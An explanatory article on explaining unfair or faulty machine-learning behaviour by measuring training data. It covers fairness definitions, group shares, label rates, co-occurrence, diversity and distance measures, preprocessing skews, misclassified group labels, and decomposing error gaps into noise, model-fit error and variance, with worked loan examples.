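# Explaining unfair or faulty AI behaviour by measuring the training data

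## What a data explanation is and what it is asked to explain

A data explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour in terms of its training data, the examples from which the model learned. Engineers, auditors and regulators look for one to find out why a model treats one group of people worse than another or keeps getting the same kind of case wrong. Often this involves counting who and what is in the data, with which labels and in which combinations, and comparing the counts with the model's outputs. If women make up a tenth of the high earners in the data, and the model rarely predicts a high income for a woman, the first fact may be the cause of the second, but the two counts alone are not enough to show that it is.

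### How examples shape a model

Consider a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its training data is a table with one row per person. Most columns hold features, such as age, education, marital status and weekly working hours. One column holds the label, which is the right answer, or at least what somebody recorded as the right answer. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Training means changing the parameters, usually in a great many small steps, until the formula's predictions agree with the labels about as well as they can over the whole table. For n examples z₁, …, zₙ and parameters θ, the training procedure looks for the θ that makes

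(1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

as small as possible, where L, the loss, is a penalty for a bad prediction on one example. Nobody writes in a rule about education or gender. The finished model has whatever rules happened to lower the average.

The make-up of the table therefore affects what the model learns. Every row has the same weight in the average loss, so if a group fills only 2% of the rows, the model can do badly on it without raising the average much. Training treats every label as correct, so where clerks recorded the wrong income for some group, it pushes the model to repeat their mistake. A feature that is merely correlated with the label can also lower the loss just as well as one with a real connection to it. Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, describes a model that sorted X-rays of hands into age groups. For patients in early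 and mid puberty, it had learned to rely on a hospital tag visible in the image, though the tag has no bearing on the age of a bone.

The training distribution is how often each kind of example, each label, and each combination of the two occurs in the data. A data measurement is a number that describes this distribution, such as a group's share of the rows or the rate of a label within that group. A skew is an imbalance in the distribution. Writers in this field usually call this imbalance "bias", but they also use that word for unfair outputs and for a technical component of statistical error, so "skew" is less ambiguous.

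### Unfairness and plain error

An investigator has to pick a definition of fairness before calling a model unfair, and a model can be fair under one common definition and unfair under another. Suppose a bank's model decides on loans for 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and we know who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
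| Would repay, and the model approves | 54 | 28 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 6 | 7 |

Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for a person who would repay, and G for the group. Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

The model approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 35 of 100 in group B, so it fails the test, with an outcome gap of 25 percentage points. (The outcome gap is the difference between two groups in how often the model gives a favourable output.)

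Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to this test. A bank could pass it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages matched, and this can happen without any ill will when there is little training data on the second group. The test also rules out a perfect model. A bank that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 60 in group A and 40 in group B, and would fail. Their alternative, equal opportunity, looks only at people who would repay:

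P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

Here 90% of good borrowers in group A (54 of 60) get their loan, compared with 70% in group B (28 of 40). A stricter version, equalized odds, also requires equal approval rates among people who would default. Those rates are 15% and about 12% in this example.

The error gap is the difference in how often the model is wrong:

| P(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = A) − P(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = B) |.

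In group A the model refuses 6 people who would repay and approves 6 who would default, for 12 errors in 100. In group B it makes 12 + 7 = 19, so the error gap is 7 points. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) defines the gap in a way that also works for a single type of mistake, such as wrongful refusals.

The choice among these definitions determines what a data explanation has to account for. For an outcome gap, the first thing to check is the rate of favourable labels in each group, since a model that copied the labels would reproduce any difference in that rate. For an error gap, it makes more sense to check how many examples of group B the data contains and how informative their features are. Equal opportunity and the error gap also treat the label Y as the truth, so both measurements will be wrong if the labels are wrong in a way that depends on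 group.

None of these tests can locate the source of a gap, because they use only the group, the true outcome and the prediction. Hardt and colleagues call any such test "oblivious" and prove that two situations with different relations among the variables can produce identical statistics, even though people might judge their fairness quite differently. An investigator who wants to know why a gap exists needs other information, and the training data is one natural place to look.

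Faulty behaviour does not have to involve a protected group. A model can be accurate overall and still fail on one kind of input, because that kind is too rare to affect the average much. Microsoft gives an example in the documentation of its Responsible AI dashboard, a set of tools for inspecting models. A team was training a model to predict house prices, using data in which 75% of the houses were newer and priced below the median. The model did much worse on expensive historic houses. The team added older and expensive houses to the data, along with features about historical value, and the results improved. The example shows the reasoning behind data explanations and also a weakness in it. Because the team made both changes at once, the improvement does not show whether the model failed because the data had too few historic houses or because it lacked information about what makes them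 expensive.

### Inputs, training data and internals

People attribute a model's behaviour to other things besides its training data. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare three kinds of attribution in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Feature attribution scores each part of an input, such as a pixel of an image or a column of an applicant's record, for its influence on the output. Data attribution scores the training examples. Component attribution scores parts of the model, such as single neurons or whole layers. They argue that the three kinds differ in what they score but use largely the same techniques. For example, one can grey out a patch of an image and see whether the prediction changes, or remove an example from the training set, retrain and compare, or disturb a neuron and watch the output.

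That difference matters a good deal when something has gone wrong. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) opens with a developer whose model predicts incomes. For one user, a 34-year-old Black woman who has a bachelor's degree, has never married and works 40 hours a week in the private sector, the model predicts less than $50,000. The developer had expected a higher prediction. She checks the model, finds that it violates statistical parity between men and women, and turns to LIME or SHAP, two widely used feature-attribution tools. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near one input and uses the formula's coefficients as feature scores. SHAP estimates how much the output changes, on average, when a feature is added to various combinations of the others. The resulting scores indicate that the user's gender and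 unmarried status contributed most to the prediction.

That may well be true, but the developer still doesn't know why the model came to use gender. The data may have included very few women with high incomes, or it may have included plenty whose incomes were recorded wrongly. Women in the population may really have earned less, in which case the model learned an unwelcome fact from accurate data. Pradhan and colleagues point to the dataset's use of household income, which ties married men to high earnings. Each of these explanations fits the same feature scores, but each calls for a different repair. Deleting the gender column is not a reliable repair because, as Hardt and colleagues note, a model can often reconstruct a removed attribute from other features.

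An explanation based on the model's internals would be incomplete in a similar way. It might identify the neurons through which gender affects the prediction, and an engineer might even be able to switch them off. But it describes the finished model, and the developer wants to know how the model got that way.

Adebayo tested existing explanation tools on this sort of debugging and found that they performed poorly. In one experiment, he compared feature scores for the same image when the model had trained on it with the correct label and with a wrong one, and he could not identify mislabelled examples from the scores. For irrelevant signals like the hospital tag, feature scores helped only when the investigator already knew what signal to look for. The tools he tried on irrelevant signals also included rankings of the most influential training examples, which are data explanations, so his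 results don't show that data explanations work better. He concludes that current approaches struggle to detect a model's reliance on such signals.

A data explanation can concern a model's general behaviour or a single decision. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) addresses single decisions. A person whom a model has classed as low-income suspects that prejudiced labels in the training data affected the result, and the method searches for different labels under which a retrained model would have decided otherwise. Measuring the training distribution is blunter because it works with groups and rates rather than particular rows, but it takes much less computation and anyone who can read a bar chart can follow it.

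### Documentation and measurement

The term "data explanation" has another meaning in British data-protection guidance. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection in the United Kingdom, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, published guidance on explaining AI decisions in May 2020. *Explaining Decisions Made With AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021) condenses it into a workbook built around a recruitment tool. The guidance, which sets out good practice and is not a statutory code, names six types of explanation. A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision, and a responsibility explanation names the people who answer for the system. Fairness, safety and performance, and impact explanations describe the steps an organisation took in each of those areas. A data explanation covers "what data has been used in a particular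 decision and how."

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists what a data explanation contains. Some items concern the individual decision, chiefly which facts about the person went into the system and where they came from. The rest concern process: where the training data came from, how the organisation collected it and who took part, how staff checked its quality and divided it between training and testing, and what they did to make it representative and deal with possible discrimination in it. Under the guidance, this information should let people challenge a decision that rests on wrong or irrelevant facts, and give them some reassurance that the developers acted responsibly.

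These requests are reasonable, but most of them concern an organisation's conduct, and it could answer most of them truthfully without stating how many women were in the data or what share of them had the favourable label. Two firms might describe their efforts to be representative in the same words and have very different data. Documentation of this kind records where a dataset came from and what people did to it, while measurement describes what is in it. An investigator needs both, because a count of labels means little without knowing who assigned them, but only measurement yields a number to compare with a model's error gap or outcome gap.

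Documentation has the better-known history in machine learning. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which first circulated as a draft in March 2018, borrowed from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics and test results. It proposed that the creators of a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what people should and should not use it for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. The team refined the questions over about two years, trying them on two well-known datasets and with product teams at two large American technology companies. One question does require measurement, since it asks whether the dataset identifies groups, such as ages or genders, and how they are distributed. But *Datasheets for Datasets* firmly opposes automating the answers, because the main benefit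 to creators is that they stop and think, so software that computes label rates for every group serves a different purpose.

### The claim in the product manuals

*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, describes the literature on fairness as "largely diagnostic". By its account, practitioners measure the problem after training and then look for remedies more or less by trial and error. They cannot yet work out in advance which changes to the data would produce the behaviour they want.

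Companies that sell measurement tools promise more. Microsoft's *Expose data biases* recommends charting how a dataset is distributed across groups, features and outcomes, so that users can spot groups with too many or too few examples. It says this lets them "understand the root cause of errors" and of fairness problems that come from such imbalances. A companion Microsoft page more cautiously suggests using the same charts to determine whether the dataset's distribution caused a problem at all.

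The boldest version comes from DataRobot, whose software builds predictive models for businesses. DataRobot's *Cross-Class Data Disparity*, in documentation from June 2026, describes a chart on which each dot is a feature. The horizontal position shows the feature's impact on the model, and the vertical position shows how much its values differ between two groups, such as men and women. Dots that are high on both measures are red. In the income example, marital status would be red if the model relied on it heavily and it differed a lot between the men and women in the data. A second chart shows the feature's values for each group. The procedure covers numbers and categories but not text, and the user never changes the data and retrains the model. DataRobot's *Bias and fairness* lists the chart's source as validation data, which is held back from training to check the model. If the company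 split the table at random, the training and validation data should look similar, but they contain different rows.

According to DataRobot's manual, a user can perform "root-cause analysis" with these charts and find out both the reason for a model's bias and the part of the training data that taught it. Taken literally, this is a causal claim that the model would have been fairer if that part of the data had been different.

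## What can be measured in a training distribution

Charts like DataRobot's start from numbers computed from a dataset. Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues (2022) argued in *Measuring Data* that computing such numbers should be a task in its own right, like measuring an object's height or weight. Their measurements can count words or pixels as well as rows. They sorted measurements from earlier research, mostly on text and images, into five groups: distance, density, diversity, tendency (averages and spreads) and association.

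Measurements of a dataset can also be divided into extensive and intensive quantities, a distinction borrowed from physics. Extensive quantities, such as length, grow with the amount of material, and intensive ones, such as temperature, do not. The number of women in a dataset is extensive, so it doubles if somebody copies every row, while the share of women stays the same. Investigators need both measures, because a 2% share may be plenty to learn from in a billion rows but is only 20 people in a thousand rows.

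A small example can illustrate most of the measurements. Suppose a bank has 10,000 old loan files and wants to use them to train a model that approves or refuses applicants. Each file is labelled with the bank's past decision.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 4,800 | 1,000 | 5,800 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 50% | 58% |

### Group shares and label rates

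The share of a group g is the number of its rows divided by the number of all rows, n_g / n. For women in the loan files it is 20%. That figure means little without a comparison. The files match the bank's applicants if 20% of those applicants are women, but they underrepresent women if half of the people the model will evaluate are women. Either comparison could be the relevant one.

TIMIT, a collection of American speech recorded in the late 1980s, shows how much a group's share of a dataset can leave out. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the data behind machine learning, reports that TIMIT's documentation classed 578 of the 630 speakers as White, 26 as Black and 2 as American Indian. Each speaker read ten sentences, so a count of recordings would give 20 examples of American Indian speech from only two people. About 30% of the speakers were women and 4% were Black, but neither figure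 gives the number of Black women, which was 11. TIMIT's makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents but left them off the published disc, so measuring the disc would not reveal that they had been excluded.

A group's label rate is the share of its rows with the favourable label, P(Y = 1 | G = g). In the bank's files, the rate is 60% for men and 50% for women, a gap of 10 percentage points. Label rates are useful for studying outcome gaps but are a poor guide to error gaps.

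The Adult dataset illustrates this. It covers nearly 50,000 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is again to predict who earns more than $50,000. Few of the women or Black people in it do. *Datasets* reports that a standard logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, was right for about 85% of people overall, 91% of Black people and nearly 93% of women. An investigator who knew how few people in these groups had high incomes might have expected more errors for them, not fewer. But when almost everyone in a group has the same label, a model can be right most of the time by predicting that label for all of them. Such a model would miss every woman with a high income, and the low error rate for women would hide this failure of equal opportunity.

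### Missing values and wrong labels

For any column, the missing rate of a group is P(value missing | G = g). This rate is easy to compute but harder to interpret. *Taming Technical Bias in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Schelter and Stoyanovich, 2020) points out that a homeless person who leaves the address field blank has made no mistake, and a program that fills in a likely address adds an error. Missing values can also look like ordinary numbers. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2025) uses credit reports in which −8 stands for an unknown number of months since the last credit inquiry, so an average that includes those values would be meaningless. For the column that records sex, the missing rate by sex cannot be computed from the files alone, because the rows with missing values don't show which group the person belongs to.

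Label errors need two rates per group. Let a be the share of truly favourable cases that carry an unfavourable label, and b the share of truly unfavourable cases that carry a favourable one. If the true rate of favourable cases is r, the recorded rate is

r × (1 − a) + (1 − r) × b.

Suppose the bank approved 60% of both men and women, but clerks entered one in six of the women's approvals as refusals. The recorded approval rate for women would be 0.6 × 5/6 = 50%, and the files would look exactly like the table above. Counting more files would not reveal the errors. An auditor would have to compare a sample of files with better evidence, such as the letters the bank sent out, and do so separately for men and women. The overall error rate would be only 2% (200 wrong labels in 10,000), but those errors would account for the entire gap.

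### Co-occurrence

Text and images often have no label column, so researchers count which things appear together. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often x and y occur in the same example with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(x, y) = ln [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ].

A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative value means that the pair is rarer than expected by chance. In the loan files, "woman" and "approved" occur together in 1,000 of 10,000 rows, or 0.10. Their separate frequencies are 0.20 and 0.58, so if approval had nothing to do with sex, they would occur together at a rate of 0.20 × 0.58 = 0.116. PMI is ln(0.10/0.116), or about −0.15, which means the pair is about 14% rarer than expected.

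Normalised PMI divides PMI by −ln P(x, y), which keeps it between −1 and 1. In this example it is about −0.06. Mitchell and colleagues cite its use for finding stereotypes in data, such as a strong association between "woman" and "smile". They note that computing PMI for every pair of terms in a large dataset takes a lot of computation, but pairing a short list of identity terms with every other term is manageable.

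PMI can be misleading when one group dominates the data. For "man" and "approved" it is only +0.03, and the women's figure looks far more unusual because both are measured against the 58% average, which mostly reflects men. PMI is even less reliable for rare terms. If two words each appear in only one caption out of a million, and it happens to be the same caption, their PMI is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, and their normalised PMI is 1, the highest possible. Analysts usually set a minimum count to keep such coincidences from topping the list.

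### The loan gap within income bands

The calculations so far have used only sex and approval. The bank's files also record income, and half of the men but only a quarter of the women are in the high band.

| Income band | Men | Men approved | Women | Women approved | Approval rate for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4,000 | 3,200 | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Low | 4,000 | 1,600 | 1,500 | 600 | 40% |

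Within each band the bank approved men and women at the same rate, so the gap is zero there and so is the PMI. The difference in incomes accounts for all 10 points:

(0.50 − 0.25) × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.10.

The first bracket is the difference between the shares of men and women in the high band, and the second is the difference in approval rates between the bands. A model that is not given anyone's sex could still learn the gap through income.

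The table shows only that the bank approved men and women with similar incomes equally often, which is not enough to conclude that it treated women fairly. Whether the income difference is itself unjust depends on things like pay and childcare, which are not in the loan files. It may also depend on how the bank defined income. If the bank chose to count only wages from full-time jobs, that choice put some women in the low band.

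Breaking the data down by another column could also make the gap reappear. If women in the low band had better repayment records than the men there, equal approval rates would mean the bank held women to a higher standard. Any such breakdown depends on a judgement about which differences between applicants are acceptable reasons for refusing a loan, and that judgement has to come from outside the data.

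### Coverage and diversity

Coverage is about combinations. An analyst picks some columns and a minimum count k, and calculates

coverage = (combinations with at least k examples) / (all possible combinations).

Sex and income band give four combinations in the loan files, and the smallest, women with high incomes, has 500 rows, so coverage is complete at k = 100. Adding eight more yes/no columns raises the number of combinations to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The 10,000 rows can supply 100 examples to at most 100 of these, so coverage falls below 10% even though the data has not become worse. The result depends heavily on the choice of columns and of k, and many of the empty combinations may never occur among applicants.

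Images and text have no such columns, so researchers use a model to convert each item into a point in space, called an embedding, with similar items close together. They can then measure density by counting the points per unit of volume. Mitchell and colleagues describe density as fairly easy to compute, even for large datasets, but hard to interpret.

Diversity measurements condense the whole spread into one number. The Gini index is the chance that two randomly drawn rows belong to different groups:

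1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the group shares. For the loan files it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32, and the maximum for two groups is 0.5. The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2022, needs no groups at all. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair of examples, divides it by the number of examples, takes the eigenvalues λ (numbers that summarise how the table's variation divides among independent directions) and computes

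exp( −λ₁ ln λ₁ − λ₂ ln λ₂ − … ).

The score is roughly the number of distinct kinds of item in the data. If we treat two loan files as identical when the applicants are the same sex and as completely different otherwise, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2, and the score is 1.65 out of a possible 2.

Both numbers would stay the same if the files held 80% women and 20% men. They would also stay the same if the bank had refused every woman, because neither uses the label. With images, the measurement depends on who or what judges the similarity. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measurements which rely on an outside model take on that model's skews, and that two datasets are directly comparable only if the analyst used the same model for both.

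### Distances between distributions

An investigator may want a single figure for how far apart two groups are, or how far a training set is from the population the model will serve. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

For the approval labels of men (60% yes, 40% no) and women (50% yes, 50% no), the total variation distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, the same as the label-rate gap.

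The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln [ P(x) / Q(x) ].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, with logarithms to base 2, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode values from P with a code designed for Q. It is not symmetric, although the order hardly matters in the loan files, where it is 0.0201 from men to women and 0.0204 from women to men. If the bank had refused every woman, the divergence from men to women would be infinite, but the divergence from women to men would be only 0.92. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each group's distribution with the average of the two and averaging the results.

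*Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (2021), which describes Amazon's measurement tool, lists all three for checking labels before training, along with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov figure, the largest difference at any label value. For a yes/no label, all four are calculated from the same two rates, here 60% and 50%, so four worrying numbers on a dashboard reflect only one difference.

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is more informative for quantities like income, because it takes account of how far apart the values are. It treats one distribution as a pile of earth and finds the cheapest way to reshape it into the other:

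W(P, Q) = the smallest possible value of Σ T(x, y) × d(x, y),

where T(x, y) is the share moved from x to y and d(x, y) is the distance between them. To turn the women's incomes into the men's, a quarter of the women have to move up a band. If everyone in the low band earns $30,000 and everyone in the high band earns $70,000, the distance is 0.25 × $40,000 = $10,000. If the high band earns $31,000, it is $250. Total variation is 0.25 in both cases. The drawback is that somebody has to supply the distances, and for a column such as occupation it is anyone's guess how far a nurse is from a welder.

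None of these figures shows what differs. Babbar and colleagues argue that the Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler numbers are not enough for someone who has to act on them, and they developed comparisons people can read. For the Adult data, they made nine typical people, or prototypes, by combining three ages with three levels of education and adding the income a small decision tree predicted. They assigned every man and woman to the nearest prototype and compared the shares. They found that a smaller share of the women than of the men were middle-aged with a bachelor's degree and a high income. In their comparison, 291 of 1,000 men and 101 of 1,000 women were above the income cutoff.

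A sentence like that is much more useful than a divergence of 0.02, though it also depends on choices made in the analysis. The ages, education levels and decision tree all came from the men's data, so a type of person common among women and rare among men might not get a prototype. Babbar and colleagues say they could equally have started from the women's data, and they acknowledge that there is no agreed test of whether an explanation of this kind is good.

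A readable comparison also needs the right names for its groups. In their credit example, Babbar and colleagues split the reports by an outside risk score and call those scoring 70 or below "low risk". In their table, about 67% of these borrowers defaulted, compared with 26% of the "high risk" ones, so either the names or the counts must be swapped.

### Skews from data preparation

Engineers usually join tables, filter rows, fill in blanks and turn words into numbers before a model trains on the data. *mlinspect* (Grafberger, Guha and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four people, two aged 60 and two aged 20. A filter that keeps only one zip code drops one of the 20-year-olds, so the older group goes from half of the data to two thirds, although the filter never used age. The same thing happens in larger datasets whenever age or race differs between the places a filter keeps and the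 places it drops.

Joins can do more damage. Suppose the bank merges its loan files with a credit bureau's table and keeps only the applicants it finds in both. It finds 95% of the men and 70% of the women, which leaves 7,600 men and 1,400 women, so the women's share drops from 20% to under 16%. The join can also change label rates. If 500 of the 600 lost women had been refused, 900 of the remaining 1,400, or 64%, were approved. The men's rate is still 60% if the join dropped men at random, so women would now have a higher approval rate than men in the merged data.

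Filling in missing values is another common source of trouble. Schelter and Stoyanovich describe a form on which women leave out their gender more often than men, and a program that replaces each blank with the most common answer. With 5,000 patients of each sex, and 10% of men and 30% of women leaving the field blank, the most common answer is "male". The program records all 2,000 blanks as male, so the data becomes 65% men and 35% women instead of an even split. If the form offered only two options, non-binary patients who left it blank would also be recorded as male, and even a better program would have to choose one of the two.

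Schelter and Stoyanovich also mention software that replaces surnames with embeddings. A rare non-Western surname may have no embedding. If the program then drops every row without one, it removes people from particular ethnic groups, even though the programmer would not think of dropping incomplete rows as a decision about ethnicity.

*Data distribution debugging in machine learning pipelines* (Grafberger, Groth and colleagues, 2022) describes mlinspect, a library that automatically checks whether preparing data changes each group's share of it. The library turns a preparation program into a graph of operations and attaches notes to the rows as they pass through. A note can hold a person's age group, so the library can keep counting age groups after the program has deleted the age column. It compares the group shares before and after each operation, warns the user if the change exceeds a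 threshold, and shows which line of code caused it. The library works with pandas and scikit-learn, two widely used Python tools, so users do not have to rewrite their programs.

The library skips operations that it does not recognise. A threshold for each operation could also miss a series of small losses that add up to a large one. And some changes are appropriate, such as removing adults from the training data for a model used in children's medicine. Still, this kind of measurement comes closer than a plain count to locating the source of a skew, because it detects the skew when it first appears.

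Schelter and Stoyanovich argue that when a skew comes from society, any technical repair is open to dispute, because whether the skew is unjust depends on people's beliefs. When the software itself introduces the skew, they have no doubt that engineers should try to measure it, understand its cause and fix it. That seems right for most accidental changes, but their argument concerns the source of the skew, and a model's error gap may have a different source.

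### What the categories stand for

Every formula above starts from categories that are taken as given. In measurement theory, which comes largely from the social sciences, a construct is what one wants to measure, and a measurement procedure assigns numbers to it. For example, mathematical ability is a construct, and an exam score is the result of a procedure for measuring it. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures the construct.

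*Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) applied these ideas to 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. Only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data, and 56.3% with details of quality control. Creators often used the same word for different things. For example, two datasets were described as having diverse weather, but one had nine weather categories and the other had three. Some creators treated size as evidence of diversity. For almost half of the datasets, creators tested a model on the data, which may not measure diversity, since a model can score well by learning a shortcut.

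Even a careful dataset can measure a construct poorly. Segment Anything claims geographic diversity for its collection of 11 million photographs. It inferred each photograph's country from the caption, using a program that picks out place names. It acknowledges that this method can make mistakes, for instance because "Georgia" is both a country and an American state. For socioeconomic status, it used the World Bank's income level for the whole country, so a photograph of a poor district in a rich country counts as high-income. Zhao and colleagues praise the project for defining its measurements clearly, which makes these weaknesses easy to see.

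Race and gender are harder to measure. A column called "race" might hold what people said about themselves, what a stranger guessed from a photograph, or a category from a government form, and the three can disagree. Zhao and colleagues note that US census categories have changed considerably, and that sorting people into fixed races can suggest that the groups are natural rather than social. They describe one team that gave up ethnicity labels as too subjective and recorded apparent skin tone on a medical scale instead. Skin tone is a different construct from ethnicity, and the team acknowledged doubts about the scale as well. Skin tone is probably the better column for studying a camera that fails on dark skin, but it may miss a lender's discrimination against an ethnic minority, which can work through a name or an address.

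Agreement between annotators is a common test of reliability. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is what chance would produce. If two annotators each label 80% of faces as men and agree on 90% of the faces, chance alone would give 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and κ is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. Among the datasets in the review, only text datasets reported figures like this. But a high kappa is no proof of validity, because two strangers can agree about a face and both be wrong about the person.

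### When a classifier assigns the groups

Large datasets often have no group labels, so a classifier is used to guess them from names or faces. Its mistakes affect every number calculated from those labels. Suppose the bank never recorded sex and uses a classifier that is right for 90% of men and 90% of women. It labels 1,800 of the 2,000 women and 800 of the 8,000 men as women.

| | True labels | Classifier's labels |
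|---|---|---|
| Women's share | 20% | 26% |
| Women's approval rate | 50% | 53.1% |
| Men's approval rate | 60% | 59.7% |
| Gap | 10 points | 6.7 points |
| PMI of "woman" and "approved" | −0.15 | −0.09 |

A classifier with 90% accuracy makes the gap look a third smaller than it is. The errors distort the figures for women, the smaller group, most. Even a small error rate among the many men mislabels a large number of them as women, so 31% of the people labelled as women are men.

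This calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to approval. If they are related, the measured gap can be larger than the real one. For example, a classifier might label every man and every low-income woman correctly but mislabel half of the high-income women as men, perhaps because it learned to associate suits with men. Then 800 of the 1,750 people it labels as women were approved, or 45.7%, compared with 60.6% of those it labels as men. The measured gap is 15 points instead of 10, and an investigator would be trying to explain a gap that is partly due to the classifier's errors.

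Analysts can correct for such errors if they know the error rates. In the 90% example, they can solve 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.26 for the true share w and recover 20%. To correct the approval gap, they also need to know how the errors differ between approved and refused applicants. Both corrections require a sample with trustworthy group labels, preferably from the same files, because a classifier's accuracy on celebrity photographs may differ greatly from its accuracy on a bank's customers.

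## Splitting a gap in error rates into its sources

When a model makes more mistakes about one group, the cause is often something other than a shortage of training examples from that group. Men make up about two thirds of the Adult income data and still have the higher error rate. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019) lists under-representation as one of many causes, along with badly chosen labels, missing control variables and training that penalises every kind of mistake equally. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) attributes differences in error rates to the use of a single decision threshold (the cutoff score for a positive result) for all patients. If sick patients in one group tend to get lower scores, a shared threshold will miss more of them, however many of their scans the model trained on.

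These causes need different repairs, and a count of rows cannot tell them apart.

### Noise, model-fit error and variance

Chen and colleagues adapted a standard decomposition from statistics to error gaps. Suppose a bank could draw many training sets of the same size from the same population and train a model on each. For any one applicant there is a best prediction, the one somebody would make who knew the true odds for people with that record. There is also a typical prediction, the majority vote of all the trained models. Noise (N) is the error that remains even in the best prediction. Model-fit error (B, because statisticians call it bias) is the typical prediction's departure from the best one, and variance (V) is how much single models depart from the typical one. For a group g,

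error(g) = N_g + B_g + V_g,

and the error gap between groups A and B is

| (N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B) |.

| Term | What it looks like in loan data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Two applicants have identical records, and only one repays | Measure more variables |
| Model-fit error | Risk falls steeply and then levels off as income rises, but the model can only draw a straight line | Change the type of model |
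| Variance | A different sample of the same size would have produced different decisions | Collect more examples |

Using the wrong remedy wastes money. If women's repayments depend heavily on childcare costs that the bank never recorded, collecting a million more files without those costs will not help much. The differences can also be positive or negative, so they can cancel out. A group with a lot of noise and little variance can have the same error rate as a group with little noise and a lot of variance, and an investigator who looked only at the gap would miss both problems.

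For yes/no predictions, the sum needs weights. Suppose 90% of applicants with a certain record repay, so the best prediction is "repay" and the noise is 10%. If 80% of the trained models predict "repay", the expected error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%. Variance contributes 20 points, and noise contributes 6 instead of 10 because a model that departs from the best prediction is sometimes right by luck. If only 30% of the models predict "repay", the majority is wrong and variance is subtracted, so more agreement among the models would increase the error.

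Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that if two groups differ in noise, no model can have an expected error gap of zero unless it gets additional information or has more model-fit error or variance than the best possible classifier. The best possible classifier has neither model-fit error nor variance, so its gap equals the difference in noise, and a model using the same information can close that gap only by adding error of another kind. If noise is 5% for men and 8% for women, no model can get the women's error below 8% using the recorded features. Equal error rates would therefore require at least three more mistakes per hundred men than the best possible classifier makes. Chen and colleagues observe that most methods for enforcing fairness trade accuracy for equal error rates in this way. They consider this justified only when the model is already close to the best possible and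 nobody can measure any more features.

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) turned a similar idea into a benchmark. They calculated the best performance any model could reach under a fairness constraint if its developer knew the data distribution perfectly, and attributed any shortfall from that limit to choices in development. On standard tabular datasets, the best fairness methods removed most of the shortfall. When the data had missing values, there was still considerable room to reduce the discrimination that comes from the data.

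### Which terms can be estimated

Variance is the easiest source to estimate because it requires only computing time. An analyst resamples the training rows with replacement, trains a model on each resample, and counts how often the models disagree about members of each group.

Noise is much harder to estimate, because nobody has the best possible classifier to test. Chen and colleagues note that without assumptions about the data distribution, nothing guarantees how fast an estimate of noise approaches the true value. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) tests several estimators on artificial data with known noise. The most accurate one compared each example with its nearest neighbours. To get a 95% range narrower than five percentage points, it needed at least 1,000 examples of each label, and with only four features it needed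 2,500. The Adult data has many more features, 105 once the categories become yes/no columns.

Chen and colleagues' estimates for Adult show how hard it is to estimate noise. One method put the noise for men at no more than 4%, while another put it between 10% and 19%, so at least one is wrong. All three methods gave a higher upper bound for men than for women, which is some evidence that the noise is higher for men, but not of how much higher.

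Model-fit error has the same problem, because it is measured from the same unknown best prediction. Comparing two types of model on the same data is easier. Under squared error, the noise is the same for both models and cancels when their errors are subtracted, so an analyst who has estimated the variance can tell which model fits a group better. For yes/no predictions, the noise cancels only approximately, because its weight depends on the model.

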